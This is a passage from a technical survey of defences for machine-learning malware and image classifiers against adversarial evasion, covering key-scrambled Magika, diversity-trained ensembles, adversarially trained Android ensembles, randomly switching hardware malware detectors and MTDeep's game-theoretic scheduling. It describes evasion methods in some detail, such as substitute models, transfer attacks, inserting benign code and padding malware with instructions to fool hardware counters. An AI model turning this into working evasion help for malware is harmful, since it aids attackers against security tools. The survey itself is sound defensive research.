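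The defence also depends on keeping the key and the private model secret. If the key leaked, attackers could use it to train substitutes. Google would then have to change the key and train a new model, because the network learns from bytes scrambled with one particular key. Google can keep improving the public model separately. Its *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a version released in November 2025 that recognises more than 200 file types.

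It is unclear whether the same approach would protect a malware classifier. Nasr and colleagues suspect that scrambling does little harm to Magika because file types differ so much. Malicious and benign programs of the same type often differ more subtly, so scrambling could reduce a malware classifier's accuracy much more.

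## Voting ensembles trained to have different weaknesses

A voting ensemble runs several models on every file, whereas Gmail's defence relies on one private model. The ensemble helps only if its models make different mistakes under attack, but the digit tests showed that even models of different types often make the same ones.

From 2019, several research groups tried to solve this by training the models together and penalising shared weaknesses. They developed their methods on images, and it is not obvious that the methods suit malware. (StratDef, a switching defence covered later, takes the simpler route of choosing models from different families.)

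### Why separately trained models fail together

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn the same non-robust features, which are predictive but easy to alter. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on these features, but usually makes it less accurate on unaltered images. An ensemble may avoid this loss, because each network can keep using non-robust features as long as the others use different ones.

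Training the networks at the same time isn't enough to give them different weaknesses. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, point out that minimising the sum of the networks' losses is equivalent to training each network alone, because no network's parameters affect another's loss. The training has to link the networks, and the four methods below differ mainly in how they do it.

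The results below are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and trucks. The size of an attack, *ε*, is the most it can change any colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 1. Accuracy under attack is the share of altered photographs that the ensemble still labels correctly.

### Spreading out the wrong answers

Suppose three networks all rate "dog" as the most likely label for a photograph of a dog, and "cat" as the next most likely. An attacker who pushes the image towards "cat" will probably fool all three. Pang and colleagues' method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), trains the networks to differ in which wrong label they rate most likely.

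For each network, ADP takes the probabilities of the nine wrong classes and scales them into a vector of length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix *M*. The networks then train together to minimise

sum of classification losses − *αH* − *β* log det(*M*ᵀ*M*)

The determinant is 1 when the vectors are all at right angles and 0 when any two are identical. *H* is the entropy of the networks' average prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread over more classes, and *α* and *β* are weights. Without the entropy term, the networks could put all their probability on the correct class, leaving none on the wrong classes for the diversity term to act on. In the ideal solution for three networks, each gives its remaining probability to a different three of the nine wrong classes.

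With three networks and *ε* = 0.01, ADP raised accuracy under an iterative white-box attack from 23.4% to 48.4%. It also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered photographs, and training took only about 10% longer.

The improvement under attack disappeared in stronger tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on the ensemble that Pang and colleagues released. Their original attack took only ten small steps, which was too few to find the most damaging changes. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from different starting points and adding a second type of attack cut it to 0%.

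Two other ensembles in the same study did little better. In one, each network learned a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, and accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The other used networks with different numerical precision. An attack on the average of their outputs reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, even though the ensemble used majority voting. All these attackers knew every model in the ensemble, so the results are weaker evidence about attackers who must rely on transfer.

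ADP has a more basic problem for malware detection. A detector that chooses between "malware" and "benign" has only one wrong class. After scaling, every network's vector is the number 1, so the determinant is 0 however different the networks are.

### Pushing the gradients apart

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) presents a method aimed specifically at transfer attacks. The method penalises the alignment *R* between the networks' gradients, which Demontis and colleagues had linked to transfer.

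The gradient alignment loss (GAL) combines the alignment of every pair of networks *a* and *b*:

GAL = log Σ exp(*R*ₐᵦ)

The most closely aligned pairs contribute most to the sum. Training minimises the average classification loss plus *λ* × GAL, with *λ* set to 0.5. Kariyappa and Qureshi also had to change the networks' activation function, the calculation each neuron applies to its input. The usual function makes many gradient entries exactly zero, which left too few nonzero entries for the alignment penalty to be effective.

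In the tests, the attacker knew the training data and the architecture, and built adversarial examples on five substitute networks. The table shows accuracy for ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks, a common design for image classification. The last two columns show accuracy under the most successful of five attacks.

| Training method | Unaltered photographs | Attack with *ε* = 0.03 | Attack with *ε* = 0.09 |
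|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Adversarial examples from another model | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

GAL helped a lot against small changes but much less against large ones. Training on adversarial examples made against a separate model worked better and reduced accuracy less, but combining the two methods gave the best protection.

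Kariyappa and Qureshi also tried an ensemble of four different neural network designs. Without GAL, its accuracy under the strongest attack at *ε* = 0.03 was 10.6%, hardly better than the 8.6% for five networks of the same design. This was a demanding test because the attacker's substitutes had the same mix of designs, but the result suggests that mixing neural network designs adds little robustness by itself.

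### Training each network on attacks against the others

DVERGE uses adversarial examples made against each network to train the others. For example, it slightly alters a photograph of a cat until one of network A's hidden layers responds as it does to a photograph of a dog. The altered photograph still looks like a cat to a person, but A will probably label it a dog. DVERGE then trains networks B and C to label it a cat.

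Each network takes its turn as A. Network *i* trains to minimise

Σ *L*ᵢ(*x*′ⱼ, *y*ₛ), summed over every other network *j*

where *x*′ⱼ is the photograph altered to fool network *j*, *y*ₛ is its original label and *L*ᵢ is network *i*'s loss. In ordinary adversarial training, a network trains on attacks against itself and has to give up the features they exploit. Under DVERGE, it only has to avoid the features that the other networks depend on.

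Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of three networks at *ε* = 0.03. Only 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one DVERGE network also fooled another. The figure was 60–70% for ADP, and for GAL, more than 80% transferred between two of the three networks. DVERGE therefore reduced transfer as the earlier methods had aimed to, at least between networks in the same ensemble.

Each network still had its own weaknesses, and an attacker who knew all of them could look for changes that exploited several at once. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy remained quite low under white-box attacks and under transfer attacks that made large changes. Adding adversarial training helped, but it left the networks with less capacity to learn different non-robust features.

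### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

GAL failed to stop transfer between two of its networks, plausibly because two networks' gradients can be at right angles at one input but similar a short distance away. An iterative attack can find the inputs where the gradients are similar.

*TRS* (2021) makes this precise by adding the idea of smoothness. A model is *β*-smooth if its gradients at any two inputs differ by at most *β* times the distance between them. A small *β* means that the gradient changes slowly, and a linear function has *β* = 0. For two *β*-smooth models *F* and *G*, the probability that an attack made on *F* also works on *G* is at most

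(*ξ*_F + *ξ*_G) / (*ℓ* − *εB*[1 + √((1 + *S*)/2)] − *βε*²)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *ξ*_F and *ξ*_G are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs.
- *ℓ* is the lowest loss that either model gives an unaltered input for the label the attacker wants. A high *ℓ* means that every input starts far from that label.
- *ε* is the size of the change, here measured as straight-line distance.
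- *B* is the largest size either gradient can have.
- *S* is the highest alignment between the two gradients at any input.

The bound applies only when the denominator is positive. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two models' gradients. It appears because the best direction for attacking both models lies midway between those gradients. When the gradients are at right angles, this direction is still 71% as effective against each model as an attack on that model alone.

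The table gives illustrative values of the bound for *ξ*_F = *ξ*_G = 0.1, *ℓ* = 4, *ε* = 1 and *B* = 1.

| Gradients | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 1.5 | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction (*S* = 1) | 13% | 40% | no limit |
| Right angles (*S* = 0) | 11% | 25% | 68% |

In this example, two smooth models with identical gradients have a lower limit than two rough models whose gradients are always at right angles. A high limit means only that the theorem can't rule out transfer, not that attacks will transfer.

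*TRS* also gives a lower bound on transfer of *C* − *k*√(1 − *S*ₘᵢₙ), where *S*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest gradient alignment at any input, and *C* and *k* depend on the attack and the individual models. *C* rises as the models become smoother, so smooth models whose gradients align everywhere are certain to share many adversarial examples. Dissimilar gradients are therefore still necessary, though smoothness makes them more useful.

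The upper bound is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. If either detector labels even one malicious file benign, its loss for the label "benign" on that file is at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). This limits *ℓ*, so the bound applies only to very small changes.

The training method built on this theory, also called TRS, adds two terms for each pair of networks:

*λ*ₐ|*R*| + *λ*ᵦ max(‖*g*_F‖ + ‖*g*_G‖)

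The first term penalises alignment. It uses the absolute value because minimising *R* itself would push the gradients in opposite directions and make the networks contradict each other. The second term penalises the size of the gradients *g*_F and *g*_G, which tends to make the networks smoother. The maximum is over all inputs close to the training example, so the networks can't make the term small by being smooth only at the example.

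The table shows accuracy under white-box attacks in the tests reported in *TRS*.

| Method | One-step attack, *ε* = 0.02 | 50-step attack, *ε* = 0.01 | 50-step attack, *ε* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, alignment term only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, alignment and size at the example only | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
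| TRS, complete | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The fourth row is the clearest evidence for the theory. Penalising alignment alone protected the ensemble fairly well against the one-step attack, but gave no protection when the attacker could recalculate the gradient. Complete TRS did best against the 50-step attacks, while DVERGE did considerably better than TRS against the one-step attack. TRS also did better than the other ensembles against transfer attacks with large changes. At *ε* = 0.06, its accuracy was over 25%, and none of the others reached 6%.

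Researchers have continued to develop these methods for images. *LOTOS* (2024) describes a newer way to train robust ensembles, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews attempts to combine diversity with adversarial training or speed up the training.

### From pixels to program features

The studies that introduced these four methods tested them only on images. GAL, DVERGE and TRS can in principle work with two classes, but malware features differ from pixels in ways that could weaken all three.

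Neural networks that take zeros and ones as input still have gradients, which attackers use. But changing a feature from 0 to 1 is a much larger step than slightly changing a colour. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so an attack with *ε* = 0.01 moves it a distance of at most about 0.55. Adding 30 features to an app, the limit in Demontis and colleagues' DREBIN tests, moves it about 5.5. The *βε*² term in the TRS bound is then about 100 times larger for the same *β*, so malware detectors would have to be far smoother than image classifiers for dissimilar gradients to give the same assurance.

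Alignment can also be misleading when an attacker can change only some features. Suppose two models have gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the attacker can change only the second feature. The gradients are at right angles, so *R* is 0, yet increasing the second feature raises both models' losses. It would make more sense to measure alignment using only changes the attacker can make.

Even if the models' weaknesses do not overlap at all, the ensemble only makes an attack harder. If five added features fool one model and five different ones fool another, adding all ten may fool both. Doubling the size of a change matters much less for an app than for an image.

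DVERGE looks the easiest to adapt, because its main idea is to train each model on attacks against the others. A defender could make these attacks with a method that uses only changes allowed in real programs. The ensemble could also include decision trees and random forests, which have no usable gradients, if the defender replaced the step that matches hidden layers with an ordinary attack on the model's label.

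### Disagreement as an alarm

A defender can also use disagreement between models to notice an attack. *When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) does this with a random forest that detects malicious PDFs. When enough trees disagree, the detector treats its answer as unreliable.

Suppose a forest has 1,000 trees, and an ordinary benign PDF receives 980 votes for "benign" while an altered malicious one receives 600. A simple majority would classify both as benign, but a rule that requires 75% agreement would flag the second as uncertain. Smutz and Stavrou note that detectors often rely on features that are merely common in malware, which an attacker can mimic. An attacker who copies enough benign features to get benign votes from some of the trees may not get them from nearly all.

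This approach doesn't require robust models, and it can work with models that have no gradients. But the defender needs a way to handle uncertain files. A mail service could send them to a slower scanner, but a detector on a phone may not have that option. The alarm also doesn't go off when an attack fools almost every model, so it depends on the same diversity as voting does.

An attacker who knows that disagreement between the models raises an alarm can keep altering a file until they agree. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that attacks designed to defeat combined defences succeeded against several of them, including an ensemble of specialised classifiers and a group of separate adversarial-example detectors. Pang and colleagues found that disagreement between ADP networks was an effective warning sign, but they tested it with standard attacks.

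### An adversarially trained ensemble for Android

Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, combined an ensemble of neural networks with adversarial training to detect Android malware. They made the networks differ by training them against different attacks, and did not penalize similar gradients.

During training, four gradient-based attacks alter each malware sample, and the ensemble learns from the version with the highest loss. The ensemble takes a weighted sum of the networks' raw scores, with learned weights, instead of counting votes. In a diversified version, an extra loss term also trains one network on unaltered apps and each of the others against one particular attack.

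Li and Li used DREBIN apps and a newer set from AndroZoo from the second half of 2017. Their attackers could add features and hide some existing ones, such as certain API calls. The table compares the ensembles with an ordinary network and with a single "hardened" network that had the same adversarial training. Detection rates are for 800 malicious apps from each set.

| | Ordinary network | Hardened network | Hardened ensemble | Diversified ensemble |
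|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DREBIN** | | | | |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 3.7% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| Detection, repeated white-box attack | 0% | 65.1% | 38.3% | 52.8% |
| Detection, imitation of benign apps | 10.6% | 80.4% | 83.0% | 77.8% |
| Detection, transfer attack | 23.1% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| **AndroZoo** | | | | |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Detection, repeated white-box attack | 22.6% | 29.8% | 59.6% | 72.8% |
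| Detection, imitation of benign apps | 0% | 22.9% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| Detection, transfer attack | 3.5% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 97.2% |

The repeated white-box attack runs for up to five rounds and uses the most effective of the four training attacks in each. The ensembles did much worse than the hardened network against this attack on DREBIN, but much better on AndroZoo. Most of the improvement over an ordinary network on DREBIN therefore came from adversarial training, and the effect of using an ensemble depended on the dataset.

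Li and Li conclude that an ensemble helps when its individual networks are robust enough. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the error of an ensemble of *l* networks can't be less than 1/*l* of its best member's error. This bound allows an ensemble to do better than its best member, but an ensemble of weak networks can still do very badly. The results don't fit their conclusion neatly, because the hardened network was less robust on AndroZoo than on DREBIN, yet AndroZoo is where the ensembles helped.

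The ensembles did best against transfer attacks. On AndroZoo, 14.5% of the altered samples evaded the hardened network, compared with 6.1% for the hardened ensemble and 2.9% for the diversified one. These rates include samples that failed to fool the substitute they were made on, so they understate how often a successful attack transfers. The comparison is also imperfect because Li and Li attacked each detector with samples made on the other five detectors in their study, so each target had a different set of substitutes.

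The added protection came with more false alarms. At the hardened ensemble's rate of 5.0%, a phone with 41 apps would show about two false alarms. With the ordinary network, only about one such phone in eight would show any.

An attacker can also use a robust ensemble as a substitute for the target classifier. Li and Li altered 800 DREBIN apps to evade the diversified ensemble and submitted them to VirusTotal, which checks files with more than 70 antivirus scanners. Before the changes, about 99% of the apps were each flagged by at least 24 scanners. Afterwards, most were each flagged by fewer than 25, although no app evaded every scanner.

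However, some of the altered apps no longer worked. Li and Li tried ten of them in an emulator and excluded two whose originals didn't run either. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but didn't run, and three didn't install. The VirusTotal result may therefore overstate how much working malware would evade detection.

### A query attack on the ensemble

*EvadeDroid* (Bostani and Moonsamy, 2023) tested the hardened ensemble against an attacker who knew nothing about its models, features or training data. The attack adds code from benign apps to malware and uses the detector's outputs to decide which changes to keep. It alters the apps directly instead of starting from feature vectors, and the changes are intended to preserve the apps' behaviour.

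In tests with 1,000 malicious apps, EvadeDroid reached the following evasion rates using between one and nine queries:

| Detector | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| DREBIN | 89% |
| Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN | 85% |
| Li and Li's hardened ensemble | 86% |
| MaMaDroid, which uses patterns in API calls | 95% |
| Opcode-SVM, which uses low-level instructions | 80% |

The ensemble did only three percentage points better than DREBIN's single linear model. It also did much worse than in most of Li and Li's own tests, even though many of the attackers in those tests had full knowledge of the ensemble. The data and apps differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But a likely reason for the gap is that adversarial training prepared the ensemble for gradient-based changes to its features, while EvadeDroid inserts whole pieces of benign code.

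The ensemble can perform well against transfer attacks and still be vulnerable to query attacks, because it returns one answer per file however many models it contains, and a query attack needs only that answer. Differences between the models help against a query attack only if they make the combined decision harder to change. Because the attack needs so few queries, a limit on queries would have to be very strict to stop it.

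A voting ensemble with fixed models also gives the same answer every time it classifies the same file. An attacker can therefore rely on each answer when choosing the next change to the file. Random switching is meant to remove this advantage.

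## Hardware malware detectors that switch at random

Hardware malware detectors monitor what a processor does while a program runs. In *RHMD*, Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues (2017) showed that attackers could copy and evade the existing detectors. They then built a pool of simple detectors and switched between them at random every few thousand instructions.

### What a hardware detector measures

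A hardware detector counts events inside the processor, such as wrong guesses about which branch a program will take. It collects the counts over a short window of the program's run, and a classifier labels each window malicious or benign. Disguising a program's code doesn't necessarily change these counts much, because a disguised program that sends spam still has to do the same work. Intel offers this kind of detection, and Microsoft has used it against ransomware, according to Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh in *Stochastic-HMDs*.

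A processor can count dozens of kinds of events, but usually only four to eight at once. This limit reduces accuracy. In *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2024), a neural network was right 82% of the time with 16 event counts and 77% with two.

Khasawneh and colleagues built detectors from three kinds of measurement:

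- **Instructions:** how often the program uses particular processor instructions.
- **Memory:** how far apart the program's successive memory accesses are.
- **Architectural events:** how often events such as taken branches occur.

The experiments used 3,000 malicious and 554 benign Windows programs, each run in a virtual machine for up to 15 million instructions. A software tool recorded the measurements exactly, whereas real hardware counters can vary between runs of the same program. About 84% of the programs were malicious, so even a detector that labelled everything malware would have looked fairly accurate.

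### Copying and evading a single detector

The attacker in these tests has a machine with a similar detector. They run their own programs on it, record its labels and train a substitute model to reproduce them. At first they don't know the length of the detector's windows or which measurements it uses. The substitutes matched the detector's labels best when these settings were right, so the attacker could find them by trying several possibilities. A neural network trained this way disagreed with a logistic regression detector less than 1% of the time.

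The attacker then adds instructions that don't affect what the malware does but make its measurements look benign. Adding random instructions didn't help, but adding instructions chosen using the substitute got most malware past the logistic regression detector and slowed the malware by only about 10%. A similar attack evaded a neural network about 80% of the time.

Retraining the detectors on altered malware didn't solve the problem. The logistic regression detector learned to catch altered malware only by missing more unaltered malware. A neural network learned to catch both, but the attacker could copy and evade the retrained network too. After seven rounds of evasion and retraining, the network could no longer separate malware from benign programs, although each round also made the malware slower.

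### Switching between detectors

A resilient hardware malware detector (RHMD) picks a detector from its pool for each window, with equal probability. The smallest pool had one detector for instructions and one for memory. A larger pool added a detector for architectural events. The largest had six detectors, one for each of the three measurements at each of two window lengths.

Khasawneh and colleagues again trained substitutes, including some that combined all the pool's measurements. The substitutes matched more varied pools less closely. With six detectors, the substitute's error rate was about 25%. Malware altered using these substitutes could no longer reliably evade detection, and more varied pools detected more of it. A three-detector version increased a simple processor's area by only 1.7% and its power use by only 0.8%.

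However, the attack could have been stronger. All the evasion experiments targeted the instruction measurements, so the attacker didn't try to fool the memory detectors directly. Khasawneh and colleagues also assumed that an attacker must copy the pool before evading it. But an attacker could train separate instruction and memory detectors on their own malware, then alter a sample until it fools all of them. Earlier transfer results suggest that such a sample might also fool the real pool, but the study didn't test this.

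### How disagreement limits copying

Suppose RHMD chooses between two detectors with equal probability, and they disagree on a share Δ of windows. On those windows, RHMD is equally likely to give either answer, so a substitute that gives a fixed answer for each window will be wrong half the time. The substitute's error rate therefore can't fall below Δ/2, however many queries the attacker makes. With a single fixed detector, an attacker who has enough queries and the right type of model can copy it almost perfectly.

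Khasawneh and colleagues use a theorem from learning theory to extend this argument to larger pools. For *n* detectors used equally often, it puts the substitute's lowest possible error rate, *E*, in this range:

(1/*n*) minᵢ Σⱼ Δᵢⱼ ≤ *E* ≤ 2 maxᵢ *e*ᵢ

Here Δᵢⱼ is the share of windows on which detectors *i* and *j* disagree, and *e*ᵢ is detector *i*'s own error rate. The upper limit shows why this protection reduces accuracy. Two detectors can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so a pool of very accurate detectors is easy to copy.

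For example, suppose two detectors have error rates of 10% and 20%. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 30% of windows, and the substitute's error rate is at least 15%. If the second detector also makes every mistake the first one makes, they disagree on only 10% of windows, and the minimum falls to 5%. (Khasawneh and colleagues give a range of 15% to 40% for this example, which assumes that no mistakes overlap.) In both cases the pool is wrong 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the better detector alone, so the defender loses the same accuracy whether the substitute's minimum error rate is 15% or 5%.

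With three or more detectors, the lower limit applies to an attacker who copies one of them, but other attackers can get below it. If three detectors each mislabel a different 10% of windows, a copy of one differs from the pool's output 13.3% of the time, while a copy of their majority vote differs only 10% of the time.

The attacker's real aim is to get malware past the pool, which doesn't require matching its answers. An attacker who knew both detectors perfectly couldn't predict which one would be chosen, but could alter malware until both labelled it benign. Khasawneh and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the detectors can evade the pool by targeting each in turn, although the added instructions slow the malware down. They left such attackers out of their threat model, but suggested a possible remedy, which is to draw the pool itself at random from a larger set of measurements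 and window lengths.

In *Efficient Hardware Malware Detectors That are Resilient to Adversarial Evasion*, Islam, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) replaced the equal probabilities with calculated ones. According to Zeraatkar and colleagues, the new schedule caught more than 45% of the ordinary malware and 30% of the evasive malware that the original RHMD missed.

### What continuous monitoring changes

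A hardware detector classifies a running program repeatedly, whereas a mail scanner may classify a file only once. At 10,000 instructions per window, RHMD's longest recordings contain 1,500 windows. Suppose an altered program always fools one of two detectors and never fools the other. If the defender picks one of the two at random for each window, the program has a 50% chance of getting through one window without an alarm and about a 0.1% chance of getting through ten.

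But false alarms also accumulate. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of benign windows and its mistakes are independent, 63% of benign programs will trigger at least one alarm within 100 windows. A practical detector therefore has to combine its outputs, and RHMD averages them over many windows.

Averaging makes the final verdict much less random. In the example above, about half the windows will produce a "malware" label, and over 1,500 windows that share will almost always be between 46% and 54%. RHMD therefore behaves much like a voting ensemble with fixed models over a whole run. Switching still makes individual answers harder to learn from, but an attacker who can observe the averaged verdict avoids much of that difficulty.

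An attacker can also spread malicious instructions thinly among benign ones. Khasawneh and colleagues accept that this could make detection impossible, but assume that attackers want their malware to run at a reasonable speed. That is plausible for malware that sends spam, but less so for malware that only needs to steal a password. Even ordinary malware behaves harmlessly for part of its run. Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Robust Real-Time Hardware-based Mobile Malware Detection using Multiple Instance Learning Formulation* that labelling those stretches as malware during training leads to more false positives.

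Continuous monitoring also means the malware is already running when the detector catches it. In an earlier version of *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) report that an ordinary hardware detector took 243 windows on average to detect malware. If each window was 10,000 instructions long, detection took about 2.4 million instructions, or roughly a millisecond on a modern processor. This is probably fast enough to stop most of the harm, unless the malware begins with a long harmless phase.

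### Adding noise to a single model

A pool of detectors takes more memory than one detector and requires varied training data. *Stochastic-HMDs* describes how to get unpredictable answers from a single neural network. The defender lowers the processor's voltage without slowing its clock, so some multiplications don't finish in time and give slightly wrong results. These errors vary from run to run, so the network's decision boundary keeps shifting. The method needs no retraining and uses less power.

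Islam and colleagues measured these errors on a real Intel processor, then simulated them in a neural network that used instruction counts from 3,000 malicious and 600 benign programs. At their chosen error rate of 10%, the network's accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The table shows results for an attacker who has the detector's training data. The attacker alters malware to evade the substitute, and transfer is the share of that malware that also evades the detector.

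| Attacker's substitute | Agreement, ordinary detector | Agreement, noisy detector | Transfer, ordinary detector | Transfer, noisy detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99% | 86% | 84% | 5.9% |
| Logistic regression | 92% | 76% | 72% | 9.7% |
| Decision tree | 92% | 70% | 33% | 6.2% |

Islam and colleagues also rebuilt RHMD and found that the noisy detector caught more than 53% of the evasive malware that the six-detector version missed. The noisy detector was slightly less accurate on unaltered programs.

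The fall in transfer is large for so little noise, and one likely reason is that the attacker trained the substitutes on noisy labels. An attacker could probably remove much of the noise by running each program several times and keeping the most common label. The noisy network still has one typical decision boundary, whereas RHMD's detectors have different boundaries based on different measurements. Noise may therefore give less lasting protection than a varied pool, even though it did better in this test.

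In the 2021 version, Islam and colleagues found that transfer increased as they raised the error rate, because the added noise made the detector worse at recognising malware of any kind. They consider error rates above 20% impractical. The defender also has to calibrate the voltage for each device and adjust it as the temperature changes.

### Varying the events that detectors count

In *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020) trained classifiers on different sets of hardware counters and picked one at random for each interval. The attack they considered alters a program's counts to fool a detector whose counters the attacker knows. It reduced a fixed detector's accuracy to 46.2%, and switching between two classifiers raised this to 77.7%. The study's headline improvement of 31.5% is this difference in percentage points.

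They also calculate that an attacker has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸⁶⁴ of guessing the exact combination of counters and classifiers. This number would measure security only if an attack had to match the defender's configuration exactly, but an attacker just has to find changes that fool the two classifiers. Many counts are related, so a change that affects one often affects others, and different classifiers can share weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues' attackers likewise succeeded more than 90% of the time without the exact positions of Magika's hidden slices.

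The improvement in accuracy is better evidence, but the attack targeted the fixed counters, not the switching pool. The result shows that altering one set of counts may not fool a classifier that uses another, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who targets both sets. Adversarial training can do about as well against a fixed attack. In *HMD-Hardener* (2021), an attack reduced a single hardware detector's accuracy from 82% to 18.1%, and adversarial training brought it back to 81.2%. Adding classifiers to Kuruvila and colleagues' pool reduced its accuracy, probably because some had to use less informative counters.

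Two theses from the University of Waterloo make a broader case for varying what a detector measures. Khodaei (2024), in *Salus*, argues that no single set of events is enough to detect every type of malware, and uses game theory to choose which set to monitor. Propp (2026), in the master's thesis *Robust Hardware-Assisted Malware Detection*, argues that combining models can't recover information that the processor never recorded. The defender should therefore vary the events as well as the models.

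Propp and Zahedi (2026), in *Hydra*, give direct evidence for this. They trained detectors on 11 sets of events and checked how often each one was right when another was wrong. Their best detector used two events, branches and wrong branch predictions. The four other detectors that counted both events were right on between 9% and 42% of its mistakes, while the two that counted neither were right on 83% and 88%.

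Propp and Zahedi's system, Hydra, divides a program's run into three slices and can monitor a different set of events in each. With 11 sets of events, there are 11³ = 1,331 possible sequences. Hydra learns a probability for each sequence from training data, draws one sequence at random for each program and combines the results from the three slices. Propp and Zahedi tested it with real hardware counters on about 17,000 samples, 90% of them benign. The malware was newer than the malware in the training data.

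| | Best fixed set of events | Hydra |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detected | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| False positive rate | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| Share of alarms that were really malware | 57.8% | 77.5% |

Unlike RHMD's equal-probability switching, Hydra's schedule made the detector more accurate than its best member. Hydra uses three sets of events on the same program, so results from one slice can correct errors in another, and it favours sequences that work well together. Its false positive rate is lower but still high for continuous monitoring. If each sample covers about ten seconds, a rate of 3.1% means about 11 false alarms per hour of running time, probably concentrated in a few unusual programs. The benign samples came mostly from benchmark programs, so the rate on an ordinary computer could be quite different.

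Propp and Zahedi leave the study of attackers who adapt to Hydra for future work. They chose its schedule to classify unaltered programs accurately, so it could use a few sequences most of the time, and an attacker could concentrate on those. A schedule meant to resist evasion has to account for how well attacks work against each model, as well as each model's accuracy without an attack.

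## MTDeep: calculating how often to use each model

MTDeep (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) classifies each image with one neural network drawn at random from a pool. It calculates how often to draw each network by treating the defence as a game against an attacker who knows the probabilities. The calculation needs only each model's accuracy and a table of how often each attack fools it, so a defender could also use this method for malware detectors. Later theoretical work shows when this kind of switching helps, and why such a table can make switching look much safer than it is.

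### The game

The defender plays against a user who submits an image, and can't tell whether that user is an ordinary user or an attacker. This uncertainty makes the game Bayesian. It is also a Stackelberg game, because the defender first commits to a schedule and the attacker then picks the attack that works best against it. Sengupta and colleagues assume that an attacker can learn the schedule's probabilities by watching the system for long enough, but can't predict which network will classify a given image. The attacker also knows the networks well enough to build an attack on each one.

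The payoffs depend on who submits the image:

- If an ordinary user submits an unaltered image, the user and the defender each receive the network's accuracy. For a network that is right 93% of the time, both get 93.
- If an attacker submits an image altered with attack *u*, the attacker receives *e*ₙᵤ, the percentage of such images that fool network *n*. The defender receives 100 − *e*ₙᵤ.

Let *p*ₙ be the probability of drawing network *n*, *a*ₙ its accuracy on unaltered images and *α* the attack intensity. The defender then chooses the probabilities to maximise

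*α* · minᵤ Σ *p*ₙ(100 − *e*ₙᵤ) + (1 − *α*) · Σ *p*ₙ*a*ₙ

The minimum stands for the attacker's response. It is taken over single attacks only, because mixing attacks can't do better than the best single one. Sengupta and colleagues write the problem in a more general form that gives the attacker a separate objective. The shorter version is equivalent because the two payoffs under attack always add up to 100, so the best attack for the attacker is also the worst for the defender. Standard software can solve the shorter version quickly.

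### A worked example

Suppose a defender has two malware detectors, A and B, and knows of two attacks. For now, assume that every input is adversarial (*α* = 1).

| | Evasion rate, A alone | Evasion rate, B alone | Evasion rate, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Attack 2 | 30% | 80% | 55% |

If the defender uses A for a share *p* of files, attack 1 has an evasion rate of 20 + 70*p* percent and attack 2 has a rate of 80 − 50*p* percent. Using A more often helps against attack 2 but hurts against attack 1, so the best schedule makes the two rates equal, at *p* = 0.5. The evasion rate then can't exceed 55%, compared with 80% for B, the better single detector.

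Switching doesn't help if the attacks transfer too well. Suppose attack 2 evades A 85% of the time and attack 1 evades B 80% of the time, with the other two rates unchanged. Both attacks now evade B 80% of the time and evade A more often. Any use of A raises the evasion rate, so the defender should always use B.

The result also depends on which attacks the defender has included. If the table also had an attack 3 that evaded each detector 60% of the time, the cap would rise from 55% to 60%, because no schedule could bring that attack's evasion rate below 60%. Any schedule that uses A for 40% to 57% of files would achieve this cap. Attack 3 is weaker than attack 1 against A and attack 2 against B, but it would be the best attack on the pool. If it evaded each detector 80% of the time, switching would be no better than using B alone.

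The best schedule also depends on accuracy on ordinary users' files. Suppose A is right on 99% of unaltered files and B on 97%. Moving from an even split to A alone raises accuracy on unaltered files by one percentage point, but raises the worst evasion rate by 35 points, from 55% to 90%. With only attacks 1 and 2, this is worthwhile when unaltered files outnumber adversarial ones by more than 35 to 1, which means *α* is below about 2.8%.

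A mail service may well receive fewer adversarial files than that, so a service following the formula would ignore attackers. This would be a mistake if missing one malicious file does much more harm than mislabelling one harmless file. Sengupta and colleagues also describe *α* as the relative importance of the attacker, so a defender could set it higher than the real attack intensity. StratDef later adapted the game to malware.

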